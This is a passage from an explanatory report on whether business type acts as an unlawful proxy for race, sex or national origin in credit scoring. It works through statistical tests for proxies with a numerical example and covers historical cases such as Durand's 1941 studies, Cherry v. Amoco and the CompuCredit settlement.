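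*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) measured capacity in a standard research dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US Census. The measure runs from 0, where one variable gives no information about the other, to 1, where the two are interchangeable. Occupation scored 0.099 for sex and 0.012 for race. Household relationship, which has categories such as "husband" and "wife", scored 0.271 for sex. The data cover occupations, not business owners' sectors, but they suggest that a broad label for someone's work reveals little about their race.

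How well business type can stand in for a protected characteristic depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable whose correlation with a protected characteristic is strong across the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta. Similarly, a trade that reveals little about its owners nationally could reveal a lot in one city. Lenders can look for such differences in the Census Bureau figures released on 3 December 2026, which include estimates of owners' characteristics by sector within each congressional district, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Data on Characteristics of Employer and Nonemployer Business* (2026).

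Almost every variable has a little capacity to stand in for a protected trait, so an auditor who looks hard enough can call nearly any input a proxy. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia. The gene is more common in some racial groups, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when a doctor uses it to predict the disease.

A model can also "use" business type in more than one sense. An auditor could change the code on a trucking firm's application to dentistry and leave everything else alone. If the score changes, the model uses business type in the first sense. The second sense concerns what the score would have been if the owner had actually become a dentist. The loan would probably be longer and the collateral different, so the score could change even if the model has no business type variable. Tschantz finds both meanings in earlier research.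 A lender that removes business type from its model stops using it in the first sense, but an owner's trade may still affect the decision.

Tschantz describes Prince and Schwarcz's definition of proxy discrimination as "capacity induced" use, meaning that the model relies on a variable because it reveals a protected characteristic. A model that uses business type doesn't meet this definition just because business type correlates with race; the correlation has to be the reason for the use. Tschantz doesn't think any one definition is correct, and warns that a rule against all proxies would either need an artificially narrow definition or forbid almost all classification.

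### Proxies made of several variables

Variables can predict a trait well in combination even if each predicts it poorly alone. Tschantz points out that the language a family speaks at home predicts whether they are immigrants much better when combined with the country they live in.

Business type and location could combine in the same way. In an invented city with 1,000 firms, immigrants from one country own 100 of them:

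| Firms | Total | Owned by these immigrants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Beauty salons | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Firms in the eastern district | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Beauty salons in the eastern district | 20 | 18 | 90% |

Checking business type and location separately would show only a weak link between each and national origin, but the link is strong for salons in the eastern district.

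Whether a model can exploit this depends on its form. A simple logistic regression adds one weight for salons to another for the district, so it cannot single out salons in the eastern district unless someone creates a separate variable for them. A decision tree can split on business type and then on location, so it can treat those 20 firms as a separate group. It would do so only if their repayment record differed from other firms', because it is trained to predict default, not national origin. Tschantz notes that more powerful algorithms are generally better at finding and using proxies.

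### Proxies that amount to direct discrimination

Some proxies are so close to a protected characteristic that courts treat the two as the same. Weerts and colleagues study such proxies in European Union and UK law, where the counterpart of disparate treatment is *direct discrimination*. Direct discrimination doesn't require intent, and a lender generally can't defend it by showing that the practice is useful, for example that its model predicts default well.

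Pregnancy is the clearest example. The EU's Court of Justice has held that refusing someone because she is pregnant is sex discrimination, since pregnancy and sex are inextricably linked. A credit model that rewarded marriage would likewise discriminate directly against gay applicants in a country where they can't marry.

UK judges require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the rule disadvantages must have the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh*, a council gave free entry to its swimming pool to people who had reached the state retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age did not. The rule met the test because everyone it disadvantaged was a man, even though it left most men unaffected.

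The EU court has sometimes accepted a looser link, holding that an employer's ban on large, conspicuous signs of belief could be direct discrimination because some religions require a head covering, even though people may also wear such signs for political reasons. But in a 2017 case it refused to presume a person's ethnic origin from their country of birth. Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that a statistical association isn't enough. Courts tend to ask whether the rule would have applied to the person *but for* the protected characteristic. The proxy must also have had a significant influence on the decision.

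An ordinary industry code is very unlikely to meet this standard. Even in passenger transport, more than 86% of employer firms have owners who aren't Black. The salons in the invented eastern district come closer, but two of the 20 have owners outside the group, so a penalty on all 20 would fail the UK test. Weerts and colleagues think a combination of variables could meet the standard in principle. They give the example of a boys' school that later admitted girls. Both men and women could satisfy a requirement to have attended the school, but adding a minimum age might exclude all the women.

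Free text is more likely to cause problems. If a language model scores "Vietnamese nail salon" lower than "nail salon", the difference must be due to the word "Vietnamese". The owner might not be Vietnamese, so the word may not correspond exactly to membership in a protected group. The lower score would still be much harder to defend than a penalty for nail salons in general.

US law has no close equivalent. Weerts and colleagues explain that disparate treatment in the US requires either intent or an explicit classification by the protected characteristic, so most disputes about proxies become disparate-impact cases. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, a US law article, proposes that lawmakers could gradually develop caps on a variable's proxy power, a less absolute approach than the European one. Such a cap would have to account for local differences, since a trade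 under the limit nationally might exceed it in one city.

### A worked example

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B. Some applicants run personal-service firms, such as hair salons, and the rest run professional-service firms, such as accountancy practices. Personal-service firms make up 20% of group A's applications and 50% of group B's. Past default rates were 12% in personal services and 6% in professional services. The lender has no other useful information, so it assigns each applicant their sector's default rate and refuses anyone above 10%.

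| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Personal services (12%, refused) | 200 | 500 |
| Professional services (6%, approved) | 800 | 500 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% |

Adverse impact ratio: 50% / 80% = 0.625

This is well below the threshold in the 80% rule. Group B also has the worse repayment record overall:

Group A: 0.20 × 12% + 0.80 × 6% = 7.2%

Group B: 0.50 × 12% + 0.50 × 6% = 9.0%

The two groups default at the same rate within each sector, so group B's owners are not worse borrowers, though someone who saw only these two rates might think they are.

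The difference between the sectors comes from cash reserves, which the lender hasn't measured. Firms with low reserves default 15% of the time and all other firms 5% of the time, whatever their line of business. Low reserves affect 70% of personal-service firms and 10% of professional-service firms, and these shares are the same for both groups of owners. The sector rates follow:

Personal services: 0.70 × 15% + 0.30 × 5% = 12%

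Professional services: 0.10 × 15% + 0.90 × 5% = 6%

Hairdressing is therefore no riskier than accountancy for a firm with the same reserves. Business type gives some indication of an applicant's group, and using it leads the lender to refuse group B more often. But by Prince and Schwarcz's definition it is a proxy for reserves rather than for the group, because it predicts default equally well within each group.

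The sector rule is also inaccurate. The lender refuses 700 personal-service firms, of which 210 have adequate reserves and a 5% chance of default, lower than the average for the firms it approves. Of these, 60 belong to group A and 150 to group B. The lender approves 130 professional-service firms with low reserves and a 15% chance of default, 80 from group A and 50 from group B. The rule therefore wrongly refuses 15% of all group B applicants and 6% of all group A applicants, and wrongly approves 5% of group B and 8% of group A.

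## Statistical tests for proxies

The lender in the worked example has no data on cash reserves, so it refuses every personal-service firm. As a result, it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. Researchers have proposed several statistical tests for whether a variable such as business type acts as a proxy. The tests define a proxy differently, and two of them give opposite results for this lender.

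### Association with the protected characteristic

The simplest check measures how closely a variable and a protected characteristic go together among a lender's applicants. It needs no repayment data. For variables with categories, a common measure is Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (each determines the other). For business type and group in the worked example:

V = |200 × 500 − 800 × 500| / √(1,000 × 1,000 × 700 × 1,300) = 0.31

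No rule sets the level at which a figure like 0.31 is too high. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) cites evidence that lenders use a mix of judgement and ad hoc statistics to sort variables into green, yellow and red lists, and that regulators have given them no numerical threshold.

Measures that average over all records can also miss a strong link between group membership and a few values of a variable. In one of Sharma's simulations, only 1% of records had a certain value, and about 92% of the people with that value belonged to the group, but the correlation was 0.19. In another, group members made up about 91% of one band of a numeric variable, but the correlation was 0.02. Business type is prone to this problem because a six-digit code may cover very few applicants, nearly all from one country.

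Sharma's own test therefore looks only at the most revealing category. Applied to business type, it finds the sector with the largest share of group members and compares that share with a threshold T:

largest share of group members in any sector ≥ T

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is how many times more common a sector must be among group members than among everyone else for the lender to treat it as a proxy. The formula gives small groups a lower threshold. A flat threshold of 95% would mean B = 19 for a group that makes up half of applicants but about 614 for one that makes up 3%, so hardly any variable would count as a proxy for a small group.

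Black people own 3.4% of US employer firms and 13.7% of those in passenger transport, so that sector is about 4.5 times as common among Black-owned firms as among others. Business type therefore counts as a proxy for race if B = 3, where T is 9.6%, but not if B = 19, where T is 40%. In the worked example, personal services are 2.5 times as common in group B as in group A, so business type isn't a proxy at either value. A lender can use the test to treat all variables and groups alike, but Sharma, who uses both values in examples, leaves it to the lender to decide how much association is too much. Sharma suggests using variables that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as a reference point.

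With about a thousand six-digit codes, some will seem to reveal membership in a protected group by chance, as when a code contains only three applicants and all three are women. Sharma recommends confidence intervals and a correction for the number of categories. The test also examines one variable at a time, so a lender would miss a revealing combination unless it had created a variable for it. In the invented city of beauty salons, business type and location each have an implied B of 1.6, while "beauty salon in the eastern district" has one of 81.

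Lenders usually delete a variable they have flagged. Sharma, who works at the lender Upstart, suggests adjusting it instead, by adding a correction g that a second model calculates from the applicant's other variables:

adjusted value = original value + g(other variables)

Training fits g so that the adjusted variable reveals less about the protected characteristic while the corrections stay small. This requires data on the protected characteristic during training, but not when scoring new applicants. In simulations where the variable was a strong predictor, every flagged variable passed the test after adjustment and kept 68–90% of the accuracy that would have been lost by deleting it.

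The trade-off was clearer in Californian census data, used to predict whether someone earned over $50,000. Education was a proxy for the census category "some other race", with an implied B of 3.2. One adjusted version kept 89% of education's contribution to accuracy but lowered B only to 2.4. Another lowered B to 1.2, close to no information, but kept only 51% of the contribution. Sharma did not test the method on loans. To use it on business type, a lender would first have to turn the sector into a number, for example by target encoding. Two truckers could then have different "sector" values because their firms differed in age, and the lender would find that hard to explain to the one it refused.

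### The input accountability test

Measures of association do not show whether a variable serves a legitimate purpose. In *Algorithmic Accountability*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues propose an "input accountability test" that includes this question. They take the idea from *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which a prison system set a minimum height and weight for guards because it wanted strong ones. The Supreme Court accepted strength as a legitimate aim but rejected the requirement, because the prison system had not shown how height and weight related to the strength the job needed, and many women who were strong enough would have failed.

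For a credit model, the test works as follows:

1. Choose the accepted risk factors, such as income, wealth and debt. These are the hidden facts about a borrower that the variable is supposed to help estimate.
2. Using past borrowers, split the variable into a part that these factors explain and a remainder ε:

   variable = α₀ + α₁ × income + α₂ × wealth + α₃ × debt + … + ε

3. Check whether the remainder differs by group:

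   ε = β₀ + β₁ × group

If β₁ differs from zero by more than chance would explain, the variable fails and the lender should drop it. A variable can pass even if it leads to unequal approval rates, as long as the inequality comes entirely from the accepted factors. Bartlett and colleagues compare using a failing variable to redlining, which penalised creditworthy residents of minority neighbourhoods.

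Suppose the accepted factor in the worked example is cash reserves. Across both groups, 79% of firms with low reserves and 15% of the rest are in personal services. Based on reserves alone, we would expect 29.3% of group A's firms and 40.7% of group B's to be in personal services, but the actual shares are 20% and 50%. Reserves leave 18.5 percentage points of the gap between the groups unexplained, which is about eleven times the standard error, so business type fails the test.

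The failure means that group B's owners are more likely than group A's owners with the same reserves to be in the penalised sector. Among firms with low reserves, 64% of A's and 88% of B's are in personal services. Among firms with adequate reserves, 8% of A's and 25% of B's are in personal services, and the lender wrongly refuses these sound borrowers.

Dropping variables that fail the test may reduce accuracy only slightly. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020), ran the test for gender on data from a European consumer lender. They narrowed the data to the 37 best predictors that also made sense, and three of them failed. Removing the three reduced the model's AUC from 0.7434 to 0.7409. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid;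 0.5 is no better than guessing.) The study tested only one lender and one protected characteristic, and a lender to small firms might lose more accuracy by dropping business type.

The result depends heavily on which factors are accepted. If the lender persuaded a court to accept unsteady revenue in a trade as a factor, the accepted factors could explain much of the link between business type and protected group, and the variable might pass. The lender must also have measured these factors for at least some past borrowers. A lender that uses business type as a substitute for reserves probably does not know every applicant's reserves, so in practice it would have to collect bank balances from a sample.

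Bartlett and colleagues warn about errors in measuring the accepted factor. Their example is an algorithm from the health insurer UnitedHealth that used the cost of past care to measure how sick patients were. Less had been spent on Black patients than on others who were equally sick, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. Similarly, if loan officers' ratings were used to measure financial strength and the officers underrated group B, the test would treat part of their bias as a legitimate difference in strength.

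Very large datasets cause the opposite problem, because trivial differences become statistically significant. With the worked example's 2,000 applicants, the unexplained gap has to exceed about 3.3 percentage points to fail the usual 5% test, but with 2 million applicants, a gap of about 0.1 points would be enough. A sensible test would therefore set a minimum meaningful gap as well as a significance level.

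### Holding the protected characteristic constant

A lender may want to keep a useful variable and remove only its proxy effect. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to do this that they say preserves more accuracy than banning contentious variables outright. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, summarise the method. The lender first estimates a model that includes the protected characteristic:

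default rate = β₀ + β₁ × personal services + γ × group B

It then keeps β₁ but gives every applicant the same value for group, such as the average. Two applicants who differ only in group therefore get the same prediction. If the first step left out group, the model would attribute some of the group's effect to any variable that correlates with group.

In the worked example, β₁ is 6 percentage points because 12% of personal-service firms default, compared with 6% of professional-service firms. The weight on group, γ, is zero because the two groups default at the same rate within each sector. A model that omits group also gives personal services a weight of 6 points, so the method changes nothing and the lender still approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B.

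Group B owns 71% of the personal-service firms and 38% of the others, a difference of 33 points. If group B's default rate were instead 3 points higher in both sectors, a model that omits group would give personal services a weight of 6 + 0.33 × 3 ≈ 7 points. The extra point is the proxy effect, and Pope and Sydnor's method would remove it.

In the earlier example of overcharged Mexican-born owners, the gap between the two sectors' default rates (7.0% and 5.5%) is entirely a proxy effect. Once the model includes national origin, the sector weight falls from 1.5 points to zero. If the two sectors are the same size, every applicant gets a predicted default rate of 6.25%.

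The same comparison can test the components of a credit score. Length of credit history may help to predict default, but young applicants necessarily have short histories. If the weight on length of history shrinks when the model includes age, it was partly a proxy for age. According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve has defined a proxy similarly, as a variable that predicts the outcome only through its association with a group. Sharma objects that, under this definition, the same variable could be a proxy in a model of default but not in a model of fraud. That dependence on the predicted outcome seems reasonable for a lender defending a particular model.

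More complex models may not have a single weight for each variable. Zhu (2024), in *Machine Assisted Statistical Discrimination*, describes a related rule, "mistaken identity", that works with any model. The lender predicts the outcome for an applicant's details x as if the applicant belonged to each group i in turn, and then blends the predictions f(i, x) with fixed weights αᵢ:

score = Σ αᵢ f(i, x)

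Everyone with the same x gets the same score. In the worked example, a personal-service firm scores 12% whatever the weights, because the prediction for such firms is 12% in both groups.

Both methods require data on applicants' groups, which US business lenders often have to estimate. Bartlett and colleagues also raise a legal objection, reading *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as forbidding any use of a protected characteristic, even to correct a biased procedure. In that case, the city of New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing how candidates of different races had scored. Estimating weights in advance and then treating every applicant as having the same race is rather different, but a lender couldn't be sure that a court would agree.

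### Why the two verdicts differ

Business type fails the input accountability test and passes Pope and Sydnor's because the tests hold different things fixed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-reserve firms that are in personal services | 64% | 88% |
| Other firms that are in personal services | 8% | 25% |
| Default rate in personal services | 12% | 12% |
| Default rate in professional services | 6% | 6% |

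The input accountability test compares owners with the same reserves, and those in group B are more often in the penalised sector (the top two rows). Pope and Sydnor's method compares owners in the same sector, where the two groups default equally often (the bottom two rows). A group B owner with plenty of cash has reason to care about the first result, while a lender accused of using business type as a proxy for group membership would cite the second.

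Business type could not pass both tests here under any distribution of owners across sectors. Low reserves affect 22% of group A's firms and 40% of group B's. If business type passed the input accountability test, with 79% of low-reserve firms and 15% of other firms in personal services in both groups, low-reserve firms would make up 59% of group A's personal-service firms and 78% of group B's. Default rates in personal services would then be 10.9% for group A and 12.8% for group B, so group would still predict default within the sector. Business type can pass both tests only if the groups have the same reserves or if business type reveals reserves perfectly.

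Pope and Sydnor's method fits Prince and Schwarcz's definition, under which business type in this example is a proxy for reserves, not for group. That is consistent with its failing the input accountability test, which shows that business type measures reserves inaccurately and that the errors fall more heavily on group B. The obvious remedy is to measure reserves directly, just as the prison could have tested its applicants' strength.

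### Searching inside the model

A variable may also act as a proxy only when the model combines it with others. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) treat a model as a program and break it into intermediate calculations, such as whether a business is a personal-service firm or whether it is a salon in the eastern district. They measure two things for each calculation.

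The first is its association with the protected characteristic:

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X|Z) + H(Z|X)] / H(X, Z)

X is the result of the calculation and Z is the protected characteristic. H(X|Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains when Z is known, H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about Z that remains when X is known, and H(X, Z) is the uncertainty about both together. The measure is 0 if X and Z are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

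The other measure is influence, the probability that the decision changes when one applicant's result from the calculation is replaced with a randomly chosen applicant's. A model has *(ε, δ)-proxy use* if it contains a calculation with association of at least ε and influence of at least δ. A person then judges whether that use is acceptable, for instance because of business necessity.

In the worked example, the question "is this a personal-service firm?" has an influence of 2 × 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.455, because swapping two firms' answers changes the decision whenever the firms are in different sectors. Its association with group is 0.04, which is below the threshold ε of 0.05, so the model counts as having no proxy use even though the answer to this question decides every application.

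Datta and colleagues use the example of a bank that chooses borrowers by ZIP code to show why auditors need to look inside a model. Suppose the bank approves a mixture of mostly white and mostly Black ZIP codes that has no overall link with race. ZIP code could reveal race, but the bank isn't using it that way. Another bank favours the mostly white ZIP codes, then hides this by also offering loans to people with little interest in borrowing, who will probably decline. Neither bank's offers correlate with race, but only the second bank's model contains a step that separates white from Black neighbourhoods. An auditor who sees only applications and decisions may not be able to tell the two models apart.

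They also prove that no definition based purely on a model's inputs and outputs can satisfy four reasonable requirements at once. One is that a model should count as using race whether it uses race directly or predicts race perfectly and uses the prediction. Another is that adding an input with no effect should not change whether the model counts as using race. Their definition satisfies versions of these requirements that depend on how the program is written. Their algorithm checks every calculation in the program and finds every case that meets the definition.

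The association measure works in both directions, which prevents a harmless use of ZIP code from counting as a proxy but makes small pockets hard to detect. Immigrants own 90% of the salons in the invented eastern district, but the association is only 0.09 because most immigrant owners in the city run other kinds of business. Sharma's test would flag the combination of salon and eastern district if the lender thought to enter it. Datta and colleagues' algorithm would find it unaided but rate it as weak. Their algorithm also needs the model's code, and it can miss many calculations that each have little influence but together have a lot, which is a real possibility in a model made of hundreds of trees.

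### Starting from the decisions

Hurlin and colleagues work backwards. They test whether a model's decisions are fair and, if they aren't, look for the variables responsible. Their tests cover several definitions of fairness:

- *Statistical parity*: the groups have equal approval rates, either overall or among applicants who are alike in chosen respects.
- *Separation*: among borrowers who would repay, the groups have equal approval rates, and the same holds among those who would default.
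- *Sufficiency*: among applicants with the same score, the groups default at equal rates.

Each test compares the observed counts with those expected if the definition held:

F = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

With equal approval rates in the worked example, the lender would approve 650 and refuse 350 in each group. It approves 800 in group A and 500 in group B, so every count is off by 150:

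F = 2 × 150² / 650 + 2 × 150² / 350 = 198

Any value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the lender fails statistical parity by a wide margin. It also fails separation, because it approves 81% of the firms in group A that would repay and 52% of those in group B. But it satisfies sufficiency, since firms with the same score default equally often in both groups. Separation and sufficiency differ in a similar way to the two proxy tests. Separation holds the true outcome fixed, as the input accountability test holds reserves fixed, while sufficiency holds the prediction fixed.

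To find the source of a fairness test failure, Hurlin and colleagues give every applicant the same value of one variable, leave the model unchanged and run the test again. If the model passes for some value, they call the variable a candidate variable. Business type is a candidate variable in the worked example because the lender would treat all applicants alike if their firms were in the same sector.

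In a sample of 1,000 German consumer loans, 310 of them to women, six kinds of model mostly failed the fairness tests when gender was an input, and most passed once it was removed. A neural network still failed statistical parity, as did a decision tree with slightly different size settings that a lender could easily have chosen. That tree had six candidate proxies, including savings, credit history, the purpose of the loan and whether the borrower had a registered telephone. Telephone registration had little association with gender or default, so a screen based on simple association would probably have missed it.

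Setting the telephone variable to "none" for everyone was enough for the tree to pass every fairness test, and the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833. However, the dataset has only 310 women and 690 men, so the tests could easily miss a gap of five percentage points in approvals, which makes a pass weaker evidence than a failure. The researchers also trained and tested the models on the same loans.

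### When a model can rebuild a deleted variable

Most of these tests end with advice to remove or alter an input. Gillis (2022), a legal scholar, argues that this approach fails for flexible models, because they can rebuild a deleted variable from the remaining ones. She calls reliance on this approach the "input fallacy".

Deleting a variable may achieve little, as the worked example shows. Suppose the lender deletes business type but still knows whether a firm rents a shopfront, as 95% of personal-service firms and 5% of professional-service firms do. The default rate is 11.5% for firms with a shopfront and 6.2% for those without, so the lender refuses those with a shopfront and approves the rest. It now approves 77% of group A and 50% of group B. The lender can truthfully say that its model doesn't use business type, but the adverse impact ratio has risen only from 0.625 to 0.65.

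Even a simple model could use the shopfront variable as a proxy for sector, and a reviewer could spot it. A flexible model could instead infer the sector from a combination of loan length, collateral, opening hours and card receipts, none of which reveals it alone. Gillis also objects to limiting models to a list of approved variables, which she says would reduce accuracy and entrench disadvantage. For example, an owner with little credit history but strong daily sales would do badly if the list included only traditional credit data. Gillis wants regulators to test outcomes instead.

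Hurlin and colleagues' results support her main point. When they deleted credit history, savings or loan purpose from the unfair decision tree and retrained it, the new model still failed statistical parity. Deleting the status of the borrower's bank account did work, but it cut the AUC from 0.839 to 0.673. They propose fixing the variable at one value *without* retraining, so that the model can't learn a substitute. This can't undo substitutes the model already uses, and it works only until the lender next updates the model.

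Testing every input would also make input review harder to evade. It would catch a single strong substitute for business type, though perhaps not several weak ones. The shopfront variable, for example, would fail the input accountability test because 62% of group A's low-reserve firms have a shopfront, compared with 84% of group B's. Datta and colleagues' search covers combinations of inputs, so it would examine a rebuilt version of business type if the model assembled it in one place.

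Bartlett and colleagues defend input review on legal grounds. They argue that a lender must justify the practice behind a disparity, and that neither an accurate model nor a correction to its results meets this duty. They had already described an earlier proposal by Gillis and the economist Jann Spiess, to test lenders' outcomes, as a test of fairness and not of discrimination. In their view, a gap that comes from a legitimate risk factor is a matter for legislators, who could change what lenders may take into account.

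Anyone testing outcomes must still choose which applicants to compare. In the worked example, the gap in approval rates is 30 percentage points among all applicants, 24 among firms with low reserves, 17 among firms with adequate reserves and zero among firms in the same sector.

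## Earlier disputes over occupation, ZIP code, school and merchant type

Long before researchers devised these tests, lenders and insurers judged applicants partly by how earlier people in the same category had performed. The categories have included occupation, ZIP code, school and even the kinds of shop a customer visits, and business type works the same way.

### Occupation and industry in 1941

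An early example is *Findings of Risk Factor Studies* (Durand, 1941), from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. It compared samples of good and bad consumer loans from banks and finance companies. The table shows some of the occupations in the commercial bank sample, which had 1,294 good loans and 1,294 bad ones. A ratio above 1 means a worse record than average.

| Occupation | Share of good loans | Share of bad loans | Ratio of bad to good |
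|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers, nurses, doctors, lawyers and similar | 8.0% | 3.6% | 0.4 |
| Typists, stenographers, accountants and similar | 24.2% | 10.6% | 0.4 |
| Business proprietors | 13.0% | 13.2% | 1.0 |
| Travelling salesmen and commercial representatives | 6.6% | 11.2% | 1.7 |
| Semiskilled and unskilled workers | 8.2% | 14.7% | 1.8 |

Durand compared factors by taking the categories that were more common among good loans than bad ones and adding up the percentage-point differences. Having a bank account scored 23, because 44.6% of good borrowers had one and 21.5% of bad borrowers did. Occupation scored 19 in the same loans and income only 5. Durand suspected that a steady income mattered more than a large one, and a borrower's occupation indicates something about how steady their income is.

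Industry did nearly as well as occupation on average (14 against 16), but Durand trusted it less. Government employees seemed to be better risks than average, and people who worked in trucking, garages and service stations worse, but Durand's *Summary of Findings* (1941) calls the industry samples too inconsistent for a reliable judgement. He also warned that splitting a few loans among many categories makes a factor look more useful than it is. Lenders with little data now have the same problem with six-digit industry codes.

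Occupations were also hard to code. Durand had to sort hundreds of them into a few groups, and in nearly a fifth of cases the borrower's description was too vague to classify. "Proprietors" ranged from newsstand owners to owners of large hotels, which probably explains why their repayment record was so close to average.

Durand reports borrowers' sex but not their race, so we can't tell from his figures whether scoring by occupation would have hurt Black borrowers. Married and single women made up 16.6% of the commercial banks' good borrowers and 7.2% of the bad ones, though the pattern was missing from four of the twelve samples. Some credit executives were surprised and suggested that other factors explained it. Durand checked one such factor, occupation, and found that women were still better risks than men within the better occupations. If most typists were women, as seems likely, a score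 that used occupation but not sex would have given typists some credit for being women. Pope and Sydnor's method removes this proxy effect, which in this case would have favoured women.

Lenders and insurers of the time openly sorted people by trade. Durand's *Appraisal of Results* (1941) mentions finance companies that gave teachers special rates, and group life insurance priced by the members' industry. Some lenders considered clergymen and lawyers poor risks. Durand was cautious about refusing anyone on such grounds. He built a credit-rating formula whose lowest class included a young mechanic with no bank account, insurance or property who had changed job and home within three years. The ratio of bad loans to good ones was four times as high in this class as in the whole sample. But using made-up costs, Durand calculated that a lender would still break even on these borrowers, because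 turning them away would also lose the income from those who repaid.

At the time, no law stopped a lender from using any of these factors, including sex. The comparison with business type is still close, because Durand measured both occupation and industry and linked them to repayment through the steadiness of a borrower's income.

### ZIP codes in *Cherry v. Amoco*

The ZIP code was the first of these variables to go to trial under ECOA. Amoco Oil had refused a gasoline credit card to Cherry, a white woman who lived in a mostly non-white part of Atlanta. Its computer scored 38 facts about each applicant, including income, occupation and Amoco's past experience with customers in the same ZIP code. Amoco rated ZIP codes from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral, and gave hers a 1. She would have got the card if her ZIP code had been rated 3 and everything else had stayed the same.

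Amoco's ratings worked much like target encoding: they turned a category into a number based on how earlier customers in it had paid.

Cherry argued that the ratings discriminated by race. Amoco replied that she had no right to sue, but the court let her case proceed because the rating had affected her directly, according to the Justice Department's *The Attorney General's Report to Congress* (1980). At trial, a sociologist compared Amoco's low-rated ZIP codes and found that the company refused more applicants in those with larger non-white populations.

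In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980), the federal district court for northern Georgia accepted that a borrower could use the effects test under ECOA. The judge reasoned that the Act would otherwise help only in the rare case where a lender admitted its motive. But the sociologist's comparison failed for two reasons. It measured the combined effect of all 38 factors, not the effect of the ZIP code rating alone. It also used the population of each area, and nobody had shown that Amoco's applicants resembled the residents.

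The judge then looked at the map herself. If nearly all white residents had lived in neutral or high-rated areas and nearly all Black residents in low-rated ones, the rating would have been "a mere substitute for consideration of the applicant's race". Every mostly non-white ZIP code in the central group had a low rating, but so did many mostly white ones, and 60% of the people in the low-rated areas were white.

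That 60% is weaker evidence for Amoco than it sounds because, as with health care firms, a poor guide to any one person's race can still produce a large disparity. The court accepted that close to 70% of the area's Black residents lived in mostly non-white ZIP codes, all of them low-rated. Suppose that Atlanta had 100,000 Black residents and 300,000 white ones, and that 70,000 of the Black residents lived in low-rated areas. If 60% of the people in those areas were white, 105,000 white residents lived there too:

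Black residents in low-rated areas: 70,000 / 100,000 = 70%

White residents in low-rated areas: 105,000 / 300,000 = 35%

The rating would then have counted against Black residents twice as often as white ones, with a white majority in the penalised areas.

The judge suggested that Cherry could have used a better test, comparing Black and white people who earned enough to qualify for a card to see how many in each group lived in a low-rated ZIP code. Segregation might keep Black people of all incomes in the same few areas, while well-off white people lived elsewhere. If the difference was large, Amoco would have had to show that the ratings improved its predictions. This is close to the input accountability test, with income as the accepted factor. Amoco won the case. The judge didn't have the data to carry out the test, and she noted that Amoco had also given low ratings to Buckhead and Ansley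 Park, two comfortable white areas.

A trucker who challenged a penalty for trucking firms would have to prove the same two things. The first should be easier to prove now, because a lender can change the business type on every past application, rerun the model and count the decisions that change. The evidence in *Cherry* included this test for only one applicant. The borrower would still need the lender's cooperation or a court order to access the model, and would have to know or estimate which applicants belonged to the protected group.

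In 1979 the government sued the retailer Montgomery Ward over the reasons it gave to people it had refused credit. Ward settled the day the case began, agreeing to pay $175,000 and stop using ZIP codes or similar geographic factors. The settlement and Amoco's victory came about a year apart under the same Act. Neither case resolved whether using ZIP codes is fair, because Cherry's evidence fell short and Ward agreed to the ban without a trial.

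### Merchant type and the CompuCredit case

CompuCredit sold credit cards to people with poor credit. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2008), it advertised one card with a limit of up to $3,250, then watched what customers used it for. (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.) A "behavioral" scoring model cut the limits of people who took cash advances or paid certain kinds of merchant:

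- direct marketing merchants
- marriage counsellors and personal counsellors
- tyre retreading and car repair shops
- bars and nightclubs
- pool and billiard halls
- pawnshops
- massage parlours

In some cases the new limit was below what the customer already owed, and CompuCredit then charged a fee for being over it.

According to the blog Hitched (2008), the company's general counsel defended the practice to *BusinessWeek*, saying that each time customers use a card, "a new decision to extend a loan is being made", and that such models were common in the industry. Other card issuers drew similar complaints, and the Center for Responsible Lending's *CRL Comments On "Report to the Congress"* mentions press coverage of issuers that treated even shopping at Walmart as a sign of risk.

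The FTC charged CompuCredit with deception, not discrimination, so it did not have to show that the model was inaccurate or that it harmed one racial group more than another. It alleged that the company told customers they could use the card wherever they wanted while hiding that some uses would reduce their credit. CompuCredit settled without admitting a violation, and the FTC (2008) estimated that customers would get more than $114 million in credits. The company also agreed to pay a $2.4 million penalty in a parallel case brought by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator. The FTC's announced terms cover advertising, disclosure and debt collection. They do not stop a card company from scoring customers by merchant type if it discloses this.

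The resemblance to business type is partly superficial. CompuCredit inferred things about cardholders from the trades of the businesses they paid. Someone who buys retreaded tyres may be short of money, or may just be careful with it. When a tyre shop itself applies for a loan, its trade directly shapes its revenue, so the lender has less to guess. A cardholder who knew about the model could also have avoided the penalty by paying the marriage counsellor in cash, whereas a tyre shop can't easily change its trade.

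### School default rates and the Earnest settlement

Earnest is a private student loan company. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans gave each applicant points based partly on the "cohort default rate" of the school they had attended. The US Department of Education calculates this rate from defaults by a school's former students. A graduate with a perfect payment record could therefore lose points because other people from the same school had failed to repay.

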